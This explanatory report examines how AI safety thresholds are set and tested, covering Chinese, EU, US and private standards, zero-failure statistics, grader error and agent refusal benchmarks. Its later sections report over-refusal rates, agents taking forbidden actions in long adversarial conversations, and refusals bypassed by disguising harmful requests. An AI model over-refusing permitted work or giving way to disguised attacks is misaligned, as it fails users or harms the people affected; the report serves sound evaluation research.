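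The Cyberspace Administration of China, the chief internet regulator, tests models itself as well as relying on companies' reports. Its tests include questions on political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024), which cites the Financial Times. The pass mark in practice may also be higher than the published one. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company, as saying that the regulator's provincial offices often demand better scores. NetEase advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits if developers think the published figures are too low, but its customers would notice if its advice were badly wrong.

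If NetEase is right, the most precise official numbers are only minimums, and the real threshold varies by office. That would let regulators demand more from a popular service than from an obscure one. But a developer in one province couldn't know whether it faced the same test as a competitor in another, and outsiders couldn't tell from a completed filing how well a model had scored.

Sources also disagree about how hard the tests are. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the question bank as red-teaming, a term for deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. Bit Wise argues that it isn't, because the tester asks a question and grades the answer without pressing further. If so, the test wouldn't detect a model that refuses a direct question but gives way when the user rephrases it as academic research. Bit Wise adds, though, that commercial Chinese models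 resist such simple tricks in practice, partly because services tend to close a chat after a refusal.

A fixed exam also encourages coaching. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that prepare chatbots for the 2,000-question test. This evidence is thin and second-hand, and it is unclear whether coaching improves a model's behaviour beyond the test or only its score.

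The rule for training data is even harder to verify, because a regulator can test a model's output but can't easily see what its developer trained it on. Bit Wise reports a claim by an anonymous technology worker in Beijing that companies may use data that breaks the rules and conceal it. Alibaba has argued for lighter control of training data and more restrictions on output. It has a commercial interest in that change, which would make data cheaper, but an output threshold has the advantage that outsiders can test it.

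### What the Chinese numbers leave out

The standard's tests cover what a model writes or draws. They don't check tool calls, payment logs or database changes. If the refund agent sent 400 euros to the wrong card and described this politely, its reply could be free of all 31 risks. A company that runs an agent for the public in China may still have to follow the standard for the agent's text, but passing would provide almost no information about the agent's actions.

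The February 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to create malware or biological weapons. These dangers are much closer to the catastrophic red lines in the World Economic Forum's list than any of the 31 risks are. The authorities attached numbers to content they already knew how to classify, but the document gave no tests or numbers for these less familiar dangers, and the May 2024 draft dropped the passage.

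Political content also makes the percentages hard to reuse outside China. The keyword library and the refusal tests cover only the political and discrimination risks, and Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's main priority. China Media Project likewise finds that the rules protect ordinary users but put the security of the regime first. A qualified rate of 95 percent therefore reflects the absence of some criticism of the state as well as the absence of defamation and racial hatred. It doesn't separate the two, though many people outside China would consider the lack of criticism a drawback.

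There is some evidence that regulation shapes models. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) compared models on 2,303 questions, and the Chinese models complied more in every dimension tested. The gap was smaller for commercial matters, where legal norms are more alike across countries. Regulation may explain this pattern, but Chinese developers may also train on more Chinese legal and official text. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the 90 percent threshold from that of the filing process or the regulator's own tests, and it doesn't measure whether compliance reduces fraud, defamation or any other harm.

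### Official documents that leave the number to the company

NIST, the US standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept. Each organisation sets and documents its own tolerance, and before releasing a system it should show that the remaining risk is within that limit.

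The refund shop could turn such a tolerance into a threshold. Suppose it accepts at most 240 euros in losses from wrong refunds per 1,000 cases. If a mistake costs 12 euros on average, the agent may make up to 20 mistakes in those 1,000 cases, so the accuracy floor is 98 percent. The framework supports this kind of reasoning and gives the shop a reason to write it down. But the right limit depends on the shop's margins and how it weighs its customers' trouble, so the framework can't be used to determine whether 240 euros is the right amount.

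In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. NIST invited comments on security by March and on identity and authorisation by April, and planned meetings about barriers to adoption in particular sectors. It promised guidelines, but the announcement contains no thresholds. Since industry is to lead on standards, any numbers that result would probably start as industry proposals.

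Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. Providers must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. A provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the high-risk category includes many systems for screening job applicants. For such a system, the metric could be the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", but a natural example is a limit on that share, such as 2 percent.

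The most important words are "prior defined", which mean that the threshold is set before the system is scored, as in the Forum's playbook. A company can abandon the playbook at any time, but the Act places a legal duty on providers of high-risk systems once the relevant rules apply, and an authority can dispute whether a provider's threshold suited the purpose. For most kinds of high-risk use, though, the provider does its own assessment before release, so an authority might look at the threshold only after someone has complained.

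The refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so its owner wouldn't have to follow Article 9. For providers that do, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that would supply more detail. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's official journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Such standards could specify how to choose a metric or how large a test should be. They could in principle include numbers for a narrow use, but one figure for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because the category includes products as different as exam-grading software and parts of medical devices.

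### A certificate for the company or a test of the agent

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs part of its work. It requires an organisation to set criteria for AI risk, assess its risks against them, choose controls, check whether the controls work and correct what doesn't. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this. The certificate covers the organisation within a stated scope, not the score of any particular agent.

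An auditor who visited the refund shop under this standard would ask who is responsible for the agent, read the risk assessment, and look for records that staff had followed up on bad results, but wouldn't normally send the agent 100 refund cases. If the shop had chosen a floor of 60 percent, documented the reasons and met it, the low figure might not prevent certification. In product certification, by contrast, an evaluator compares a specific product with specific requirements, usually through tests, and the certificate covers the version evaluated or later ones that match it.

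For agents, product tests and management-system audits complement each other. A product test can measure how often the refund agent pays the wrong person, but the result applies only to the version tested. Because a company may change its agent every few weeks, a buyer needs a recent test. An audit doesn't produce a failure rate, but it can show whether the company retests after each change and who may stop a release. A buyer needs this information to judge whether anyone will notice next month's errors.

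Singapore's guidance for agents focuses more on testing, although it isn't a certification scheme. IMDA advises organisations to test repeatedly on varied data, which helps them get a trustworthy measurement, but they still have to decide which result is good enough.

AIUC-1, the private certificate for agents, combines regular outside tests with an audit. BSI, the UK's national standards body, audits operational controls for the scheme. BSI publishes British Standards, which committees of outside experts draft and open to public comment, but it also runs a business that audits companies. Its work for AIUC-1 is part of that business. This work doesn't make AIUC-1 a British Standard or mean that a public body has approved the scheme's requirements, though a buyer could get that impression.

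An audit of operational controls can establish that a company keeps logs, limits who may change the agent and has a working plan for failures. BSI has long experience of such checks and would damage its reputation by approving records that didn't exist, so its audit is more credible than a company's own statement. But AIUC-1's published requirements set no pass mark, so BSI can't confirm that an agent met one.

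### Should officials set the numbers?

As with the Forum's playbook, the case for leaving numbers to companies is that the right figure depends on the use. Even the Chinese standard sets no further percentage for services in higher-stakes fields such as medical information, finance and public security, and instead requires protection appropriate to the level of risk. An official number can also become outdated. The 90 percent figure has not changed since October 2023, although models have improved greatly since then, and a limit that was demanding at first may now screen out very few of them.

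Agents' work is also too varied for any official test to cover all of it, so the refund shop would have to choose its own test cases even if there were an official minimum accuracy.

Companies have reasons to choose lenient thresholds, which let them launch sooner while other people bear part of the harm from mistakes. A shop loses money when its agent overpays a claim, so it has some incentive to prevent that. When the agent wrongly rejects an honest claim, the customer loses and the shop may gain. Left to itself, the shop will probably set a stricter limit on overpayments than on wrongful rejections. NIST's framework doesn't prevent this, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might accept it if the paperwork was in order. The AI Act gives an authority grounds to intervene, but only for high-risk systems.

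This objection is strong, but fixing the number isn't enough to resolve it. Although Chinese developers can't lower the 90 percent requirement, they write the test questions and could make them easy. Outsiders are less likely to notice an easy test than a low threshold. The regulator's own tests limit this problem because developers don't control those questions.

If an authority could standardize only the test or the threshold, standardizing the test would probably do more good. If every refund agent had to take the same well-designed test and publish its results, with wrong payments and wrong refusals listed separately, a shop could apply its own threshold and a customer could see which shops had chosen a low one. A common threshold gives shops and customers little to compare if each company uses a different test. However, companies would train their agents for a common test, so someone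 would have to keep part of it secret and replace the questions regularly. Some dangers are also severe enough to need a limit that no company may relax.

The table compares the official documents with the company and private ones.

| Document | Numbers | Test method | Stated evidence for the numbers | Who checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025, from SAMR and SAC | 90 percent safe output; 5 percent limit for data sources; 95 and 5 percent refusal rates for reference | Question banks and minimum samples, for reference | None | Mostly the company; regulators also run their own tests | Recommended, but supports a mandatory filing |
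| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider sets them before testing | The provider chooses it; standards may add detail | The provider must choose thresholds that suit the purpose | Usually the provider; authorities can investigate | Law for high-risk systems, once the relevant rules apply |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | None; each organisation sets its risk tolerance | General practices for measuring risk | No number to support | The organisation | Voluntary |
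| ISO/IEC 42001 | No pass mark for AI systems | Audit of how the organisation manages AI | No number to support | An outside auditor, if the company seeks a certificate | Voluntary |
| IMDA guidance for agents | No pass mark in its testing advice | Repeated tests on varied data | No number to support | The organisation | Voluntary |
| World Economic Forum playbook | The company sets them for each risk tier | Sandbox tests with repeated runs; no minimum size | The company's own experts | A risk owner inside the company | Voluntary |
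| AIUC-1 | No pass mark | Outside tests at least every three months; audit of controls | No number to support | AIUC and its accredited auditors | Private scheme |
| *Launch readiness* | 80, 90 or 95 percent; 100 percent on critical cases | Ordinary and adversarial cases; no minimum size | An argument about stakes, without data | The company | None |

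## What a test can show about a 100 percent refusal rate

The refund shop's agent passed all 50 red-line tests, which is good evidence that it doesn't break the rules often but poor evidence that it almost never breaks them. A short calculation gives the limit on what a perfect score can prove, and several common testing habits lower that limit.

### What 50 clean tests prove

Let *p* be the agent's long-run violation rate. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent with a 1 percent violation rate passes 50 tests with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 percent, so the shop would approve it more often than not.

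To find the upper confidence bound, statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the 95 percent bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 50 tests the bound is 5.8 percent, or about one forbidden refund in every 17 attempts. An agent with a higher rate would pass all 50 tests less than 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the agent's rate is below 5.8 percent, because that probability would also depend on what the shop knew about the agent beforehand.

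| Clean tests | 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate | Chance that an agent with a 1 percent rate passes | Chance that an agent with a 0.1 percent rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 percent | 60.5 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 4.9 percent | 74.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 0.004 percent | 36.8 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | Practically zero | 5.0 percent |

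The shop therefore needs about 3,000 clean tests to support the claim "below 0.1 percent." Even at 0.1 percent, 10,000 red-line requests would lead to about 10 forbidden refunds. To claim that it expects less than one violation in its next *N* red-line requests, the shop needs about 3*N* clean tests. A small shop can manage this, but the number of tests becomes impractical for a company with millions of customers.

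Doctors have the same problem with complications that haven't happened yet. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Some statistical methods can still suggest zero risk. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results, so if there were no failures, it has only zeros to resample and returns an interval from zero to zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which compares pairs of model answers, warns about this and uses the exact formula with 0.025 in place of 0.05, because it splits the 5 percent between the two ends of the interval. This makes the bound for 50 tests without a failure 7.1 percent. Since the bound depends on the convention, a test report should specify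 which one it uses.

Accuracy scores are uncertain too. The shop's 95 correct cases out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 89 to 98 percent. An agent with a true accuracy of 92 percent would reach the shop's floor in about 18 percent of such tests, while one at exactly 95 percent would miss it in about 38 percent. The shop would need at least 99 correct cases out of 100 to be 95 percent confident that the agent meets the floor.

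### Fifty tests or ten

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the shop's 50 red-line requests are ten tricks in five wordings each. If the agent always responds the same way to all five wordings of a trick, the shop has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Usually the agent's responses would be only partly correlated, and the right upper bound would lie between 5.8 and 26 percent.

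*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refused 39 hacking exercises three times each, in all 117 runs. If the runs count as 117 independent tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the model's non-refusal rate is 2.5 percent, but if they count as only 39, it is 7.4 percent. The higher bound is probably more appropriate, because the refusals came before any tool call and apparently from a policy filter, and a filter that blocks an exercise once will probably block it again.

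Repeated runs reveal some failures that a single run misses. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested tool-using agents against simulated attackers in long conversations. They counted a combination of scenario and attack as failed if at least one run ended in the forbidden action. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 percent of combinations failed in a single run and 11 percent within ten runs. If every combination had the same 3 percent chance of failing on each run, about 26 percent would have failed within ten, so the failures seem to cluster in certain combinations. The shop can estimate an average rate better with 500 different requests than with 50 requests run ten times each, but it needs some repeats to find requests that work only occasionally.

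The length of each test also matters. When Asif and colleagues stopped the conversations after one turn, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe rates of zero. Over full conversations, the rates were 2 and 4 percent. The shop's testers could have got their 100 percent refusal rate by ending each conversation after the first refusal.

### Attackers, retries and updates

The upper bound applies only to requests drawn at random from the same population as the test requests. Fraudsters repeat whatever works, so an average violation rate of 0.1 percent is little protection once they find a wording that gets through. Asif and colleagues found that attackers who could see the agent's replies and adapt to them caused 1.6 to 4 times as many unsafe outcomes as attackers who couldn't. The fourfold increase is imprecise because it is calculated from rounded rates of 1 and 4 percent, but the rate of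 unsafe outcomes rose for all 13 models.

A shop that worries about fraud therefore also needs testers who search for failures. If they find none, the rule of three doesn't apply, because they didn't sample at random. Their result is evidence of how hard the agent is to break for people with their skills and time, and the shop should report it separately.

Some attacks also need several steps. A fraudster might get the agent to accept a false identity, record an unreturned item as returned, change the card, and then pay. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what clean tests of the separate steps prove about a long series of attempts. The paper is about agents that attempt dangerous tasks, but the same mathematics applies to a fraudster. Suppose each step succeeds with a small probability *p* and the attacker makes *B* attempts at individual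 steps. The chance of completing all four is about $Bp^4$ if every failure sends the attacker back to the start. If the attacker keeps completed steps after a failure, the chance is about $(Bp)^4/24$, which is far larger when *B* is large.

In one example, testers try each of four steps ten times and never succeed. At 97.5 percent confidence, these results imply that the overall risk stays below 1 percent for at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if they erase none. The shop could therefore reduce its risk by making the agent check identity and returns again in every chat. The tests can't confirm the calculation's assumption that real attackers never have a better chance at any step than the testers had, even after learning from earlier attempts.

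A clean result also means less if it is the best of several. An agent that violates the rule on 5 percent of requests has about an 8 percent chance of passing a 50-request test. If its team may run the test up to ten times with new requests and keep the first pass, the chance rises to about 55 percent. A manager who sees only the passing run cannot tell that there were others.

When a team repairs an agent that failed and reruns the same requests, a pass mostly shows that those particular requests no longer work. To estimate the violation rate, the team needs new requests that nobody used in the repair. The agent also needs new tests after a later change, unless the shop has good reasons to think the change made no difference. In that case, the shop's claim depends on those reasons as well as the 50 tests.

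### When the grader is wrong

The shop's testers check the payment log, which is a close to ideal way to grade the test because it records whether a forbidden refund went out. Grading other red lines, such as a ban on giving medical advice, requires interpreting text, and in large tests an AI model usually does this.

Wrong flags make a zero-tolerance rule unworkable. In 1,000 tests with no true violation, a grader that wrongly flags 1 percent produces about 10 false failures, so even a perfect agent would almost never pass. Missed violations make an agent look safer than it is. If the grader misses 20 percent of violations, it catches one on each request with probability 0.8*p*, so the shop has to divide its upper bound by 0.8. The upper bound after fifty clean tests is then 7.3 percent, and showing that the violation rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,750 clean tests instead of 3,000.

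Several recent papers checked their AI graders against human judgments. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) did so for harmful requests hidden across several images, and *SARSteer* (2025) did so for models that take audio input. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studied how the tense and language of a request affect refusals. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) graded the accuracy of answers to legal questions, where a "violation" is a wrong answer.

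| Source | Violations or wrong answers that the grader missed | Acceptable answers that it wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* | 7.9 percent (19 of 240) | 8.9 percent (12 of 135) |
| *SARSteer* | 1.6 percent (3 of 186) | 13.7 percent (43 of 314) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | About 13 percent | About 13 percent |
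| *Beyond Case Law* | 3 percent | 15 percent |

The figures given here for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* differ from the published ones. The paper says its grader had a miss rate of 9.6 percent, which it takes to mean one violation in ten, but that rate is 26 misses out of all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. The paper's other figures imply about 194 violations, so the grader missed about 13 percent of them.

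Errors this large would make it hard to tell whether an agent meets most thresholds. If the error rates from *Beyond Case Law* applied to refunds, an agent that handled 95 percent of cases correctly would score about 81 percent. All four graders in the table wrongly fail far more than 1 percent of acceptable answers, so none could be used to enforce zero tolerance without human review.

Graders do worse on responses to deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with more than 6,000 human labels and found that, on a balanced sample, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. The sample contained only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, so it leaves out the easy refusals and can't provide a general miss rate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with people on 103 of 132 clear-cut responses, but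 that sample deliberately included many cases where graders disagreed. Graders also err in different directions, so a shop can't assume that its grader is strict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse.

Adding more AI graders has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded medical answers that another grader had misgraded. They gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the 27.5 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found types of request on which graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

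An AI grader can also flag a violation that never gets counted in the score. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated release check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 separate defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI grader had noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the release check, which only responded to crashes and a few fixed rules. The conversations were simulated and came from one company, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but any company could make the same mistake and get a perfect score as a result.

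Testers can look for both problems by planting violations. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes this method for medical agents. Researchers insert known errors into records of correct work, then count how many the grader catches, with a separate count for the most harmful ones. The refund shop could add 100 records containing forbidden refunds to those being graded and count how many lead to a failed test.

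### Correcting for grader error

Once the shop knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the result. If the grader flags a share *r* of the tests, catches a share *s* of true violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable responses, the estimated violation rate is

$$\frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the grader flags 30 of 1,000 tests, catches 80 percent of violations (*s* = 0.80) and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable responses. The estimated violation rate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines this kind of correction with a confidence interval. However, the formula fails when the grader flags nothing, which is the result that interests the shop most. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the estimate is then zero or negative however many violations the grader missed. The shop can still divide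 the rule-of-three bound by *s*, but only if it has measured *s* separately.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the threshold. If the shop tolerates a violation rate of *α*, the same grader should flag a share of $f + (s - f)\alpha$ when the agent is exactly at the limit. For a limit of 1 percent, that share is 1.79 percent. The method then subtracts a margin to allow for chance variation in both the large AI-graded test and the smaller human-labelled sample the shop used to measure *s* and *f*.

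That margin can decide whether an agent passes. With 10,000 AI-graded tests and a human-labelled sample of 100 violations and 1,000 acceptable responses, the agent passes if the grader flags fewer than about 1.2 percent of the tests. A perfect agent would pass narrowly if the grader wrongly flagged 1 percent. If the human-labelled sample has only 200 acceptable responses, the limit drops to about 0.6 percent, and even a perfect agent would normally fail. Feng and colleagues caution that their approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, and one of their main simulations used a tolerance of 25 percent, far more than a red line would allow.

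For red lines, it is probably simpler to have people check every flagged test and a random sample of the others. Checking the flags removes most false failures. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged tests contain no violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of violations among all unflagged tests. But people miss things too. When two reviewers independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists.

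### Estimating rare failures from smaller tests

By the rule of three, showing that a violation rate is below one in a million takes three million tests with no violations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures happen from fewer tests, but all of these methods need assumptions to make up for the tests that weren't run.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest one in a sample tends to grow predictably as the sample gets larger. Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. If the trend continues, the worst of 10,000 would do so about once in 100. The researchers made successful forecasts for up to a thousand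 times as many requests as they had tested. The shop can use this method to detect a risk before it has seen any violation. However, the method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, which would no longer be true if a new trick spread among fraudsters.

Other methods break a rare failure into less rare stages. If one answer in ten starts to go wrong, one in ten of those gets worse, and so on through four stages, the overall probability is one in 10,000, but testers can measure each stage with a few hundred runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to half-written answers. They use more of their runs on the ones that seem to be heading for a failure, then weight the results to correct for this. To spot those answers they use the model's internal signals, which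 a developer can access but a shop that rents a commercial model usually can't.

The estimates can be too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that lets testers penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. This suits red lines, where an underestimate lets a real failure through and an overestimate mostly wastes the testers' time.

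*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a type testers haven't seen. One clue is the number of types they have seen exactly once. If the shop's testers have found twelve kinds of mistake and nine appeared only once, there are probably more kinds they haven't found. The paper's bound on this chance remains valid even if testers watch the results and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. It still depends on the test sessions resembling real use and on people sorting failures into sensible types.

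These methods are mostly too demanding for a shop. It would do better to lock the payment tool where it can and make weaker claims about the rest.

### A zero-tolerance rule that can be tested

"The agent never sends a forbidden refund" can remain the shop's policy goal. A release test needs a narrower rule, such as this one:

> Before each release, testers draw 300 red-line requests at random from the current scenario bank. They use no more than one wording of each trick and nothing the team used to build or repair the agent. They run each request once, as a full conversation, and check the payment log to see whether a forbidden refund went out. One violation stops the release. If there is none, the shop may claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 requests of this kind lead to a forbidden refund.

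Testing 300 requests is a compromise. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 requests, and few shops could write 3,000 that differ in more than wording. A shop with only 50 distinct requests can use the same rule, but it should claim only a failure rate below 6 percent.

The rule will sometimes stop a good agent, since one with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The shop could instead run about 475 tests and allow one violation, which would support the same claim and let that agent pass 92 percent of the time. That would be reasonable for minor errors, but a shop that accepts a red-line violation, such as a forbidden refund, because its sample was large enough has effectively abandoned zero tolerance.

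After a violation, the team finds the cause, repairs the agent or the payment tool, and draws 300 new requests. The failed run stays in the record. If someone argues that the log was wrong, a person outside the team decides and writes down why. The shop should also limit how many tests the agent can fail before the team has to redesign it. An agent that breaks the rule on 1 percent of requests has about a 5 percent chance of passing each new test, so with unlimited attempts it will eventually pass even if the repairs don't lower that rate.

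## How often agents refuse in controlled tests

Researchers have tested dozens of agents on tasks they should refuse. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 100 percent, and the design of the test can affect the rate as much as the choice of model. Some of the agents that refused most often also refused harmless tasks, and some that refused least often did very little harm.

### The price of caution

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The harmful tasks vary in length and in how well the request hides its purpose. One presents a search for sellers of bomb-making materials as part of an agricultural research project. Six specialists checked the tasks and the labels marking each step as harmful or harmless. The tools returned prepared outputs, so the agents' actions had no real effects.

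The researchers tested each model in two settings. In the realistic setting, the model chose its own tools from a set of 53. In the idealised setting, the researchers supplied the right tool for every step and the model only filled in the details. Each model ran twice in each setting, once with some randomness in its output and once without. The table shows the results without randomness for five of the models, in percent.

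| Model | Harmful tasks refused, realistic | Harmless tasks refused, realistic | Harmful tasks refused, idealised | Harmless tasks refused, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 8.3 | 91.5 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0 | 10.0 | 95.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4 | 0 | 93.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 1.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0 | 19.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that having to choose tools makes a model less cautious. That may be right, but in the idealised setting GPT-5 refused more harmless tasks as well as more harmful ones. The gap between the two refusal rates grew only from 70 to 73 points, so GPT-5 became more cautious without getting much better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones. Perhaps a list of tools makes any request look more suspicious. The increase in over-refusals was also only six tasks, from 5 of 60 to 11.

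A shop could use such figures to decide how cautious its refund agent should be. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are forbidden. With GPT-5's realistic rates, the agent would refuse about 8 of the 10 forbidden requests and about 80 of the 990 allowed ones. With the idealised rates, it would refuse about 9 forbidden requests and about 180 allowed ones. The rates come from very different tasks, so only the method applies to refunds.

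More generally, let *q* be the share of requests that are forbidden. Suppose a stricter setting raises the refusal rate on forbidden requests by $\Delta R$ and the over-refusal rate by $\Delta O$. The stricter setting is worth having only if one violation costs more than

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{\Delta O}{\Delta R}$$

times as much as one wrongful refusal. In the example, the multiple is about 73. If only 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden, it rises to about 730, because the agent then annoys far more honest customers for each violation it prevents.

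A checklist that demands only 100 percent refusal leaves out this calculation. A developer whose agent falls short can always get closer by making it refuse more, until it refuses everything. On these tasks, none of the eight models would have met the Chinese standard, which requires at least 95 percent refusal and at most 5 percent over-refusal. GPT-5-Mini reached 95 percent refusal in the idealised setting but also refused a third of the harmless tasks. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused no harmless tasks but fell just short of 95 percent refusal.

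The Qwen model also shows that a cautious agent doesn't always refuse many harmless tasks. It matched GPT-5 fairly closely on harmful tasks in both settings and refused none of the 60 harmless ones, although that sample is too small to rule out a true over-refusal rate of nearly 5 percent.

Nearly every model refused less often when a task's harmful purpose was well hidden. When the researchers asked beforehand whether the tasks could do harm, the models put the probability above 99 percent, so a failure to see the danger doesn't fully explain the drop in refusals.

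### Long tasks and their harmless twins

Newer models do better, at least in BLINDSPOT, Asif and colleagues' test of long conversations with simulated attackers. The test covers 13 models and 35 scenarios, such as sharing a confidential report, and conversations average about 15 turns. Programs graded the results by checking the tool records and any changed data. AI judges graded the results where the records were not enough, and people reviewed the doubtful cases.

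| Model | Unsafe completions (percent) | Correct refusals (percent) | Legitimate tasks completed (percent) | Over-refusals (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 78 | 94 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 67 | 72 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 71 | 97 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 64 | 89 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58 | 12 | 61 | 33 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest unsafe rate of the 13 models tested, none of which were from the GPT-6 generation. Even an agent that broke a red line on 2 percent of requests would pass the shop's 300-request test only about once in 430 attempts.

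Mistral Large 3 did badly on both kinds of task, so a high over-refusal rate doesn't indicate safety. The trade-off appears between Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. Asif and colleagues gave the models "safe twins", permitted requests that closely resemble forbidden ones. Opus completed 74 percent of them and Llama 98 percent. If 1 percent of the shop's requests were forbidden and these rates applied, choosing Opus over Llama would prevent one forbidden refund for roughly every 800 legitimate requests it left undone. A shop that could lock its payment tool would do better to lock it and use Llama.

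The benchmark also combines the results into one score per model. The published scores match the geometric mean of two numbers, the share of runs without an unsafe completion and the share of legitimate tasks completed:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{(1-u) \times b}$$

Here *u* is the unsafe rate and *b* is the completion rate. An agent that refuses everything has *b* = 0 and scores zero, so the score avoids the main fault of a plain refusal rate. But it is unsuitable for red lines, because Llama scores 95 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96 even though Llama's unsafe rate is more than three times as high.

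These figures are preliminary, and some are inconsistent. Llama's 97 percent completion and 10 percent over-refusal add up to more than 100, so they can't be separate shares of the same runs. Perhaps the graders counted some tasks in both groups, because an agent can impose a needless restriction and still finish the task. The paper also describes more than 2,500 runs, with over 500 in each outcome group. One of those groups is runs cut short by a technical fault, yet such runs made up only 2 to 5 percent of each model's total. The rates may come from a different set of runs, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

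The timing of failures matters for test design. In a group of 16 unsafe runs, no agent failed in the first four turns, and half of the failures came after turn 10. Some agents refused the forbidden action at first and took it later.

### Refusing and doing no harm

An agent can refuse rarely and still do little harm. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first to each model alone and then to agents built on it, running each request three times. Three GPT-5.5 judges decided whether an answer was harmful, and a separate program looked for words typical of a refusal. The results below are for direct, undisguised requests.

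| System | Explicit refusals (percent) | Harmful answers (percent) | Neither, at least (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| DrugAgent built on GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0 | 2.7 | 51.3 |
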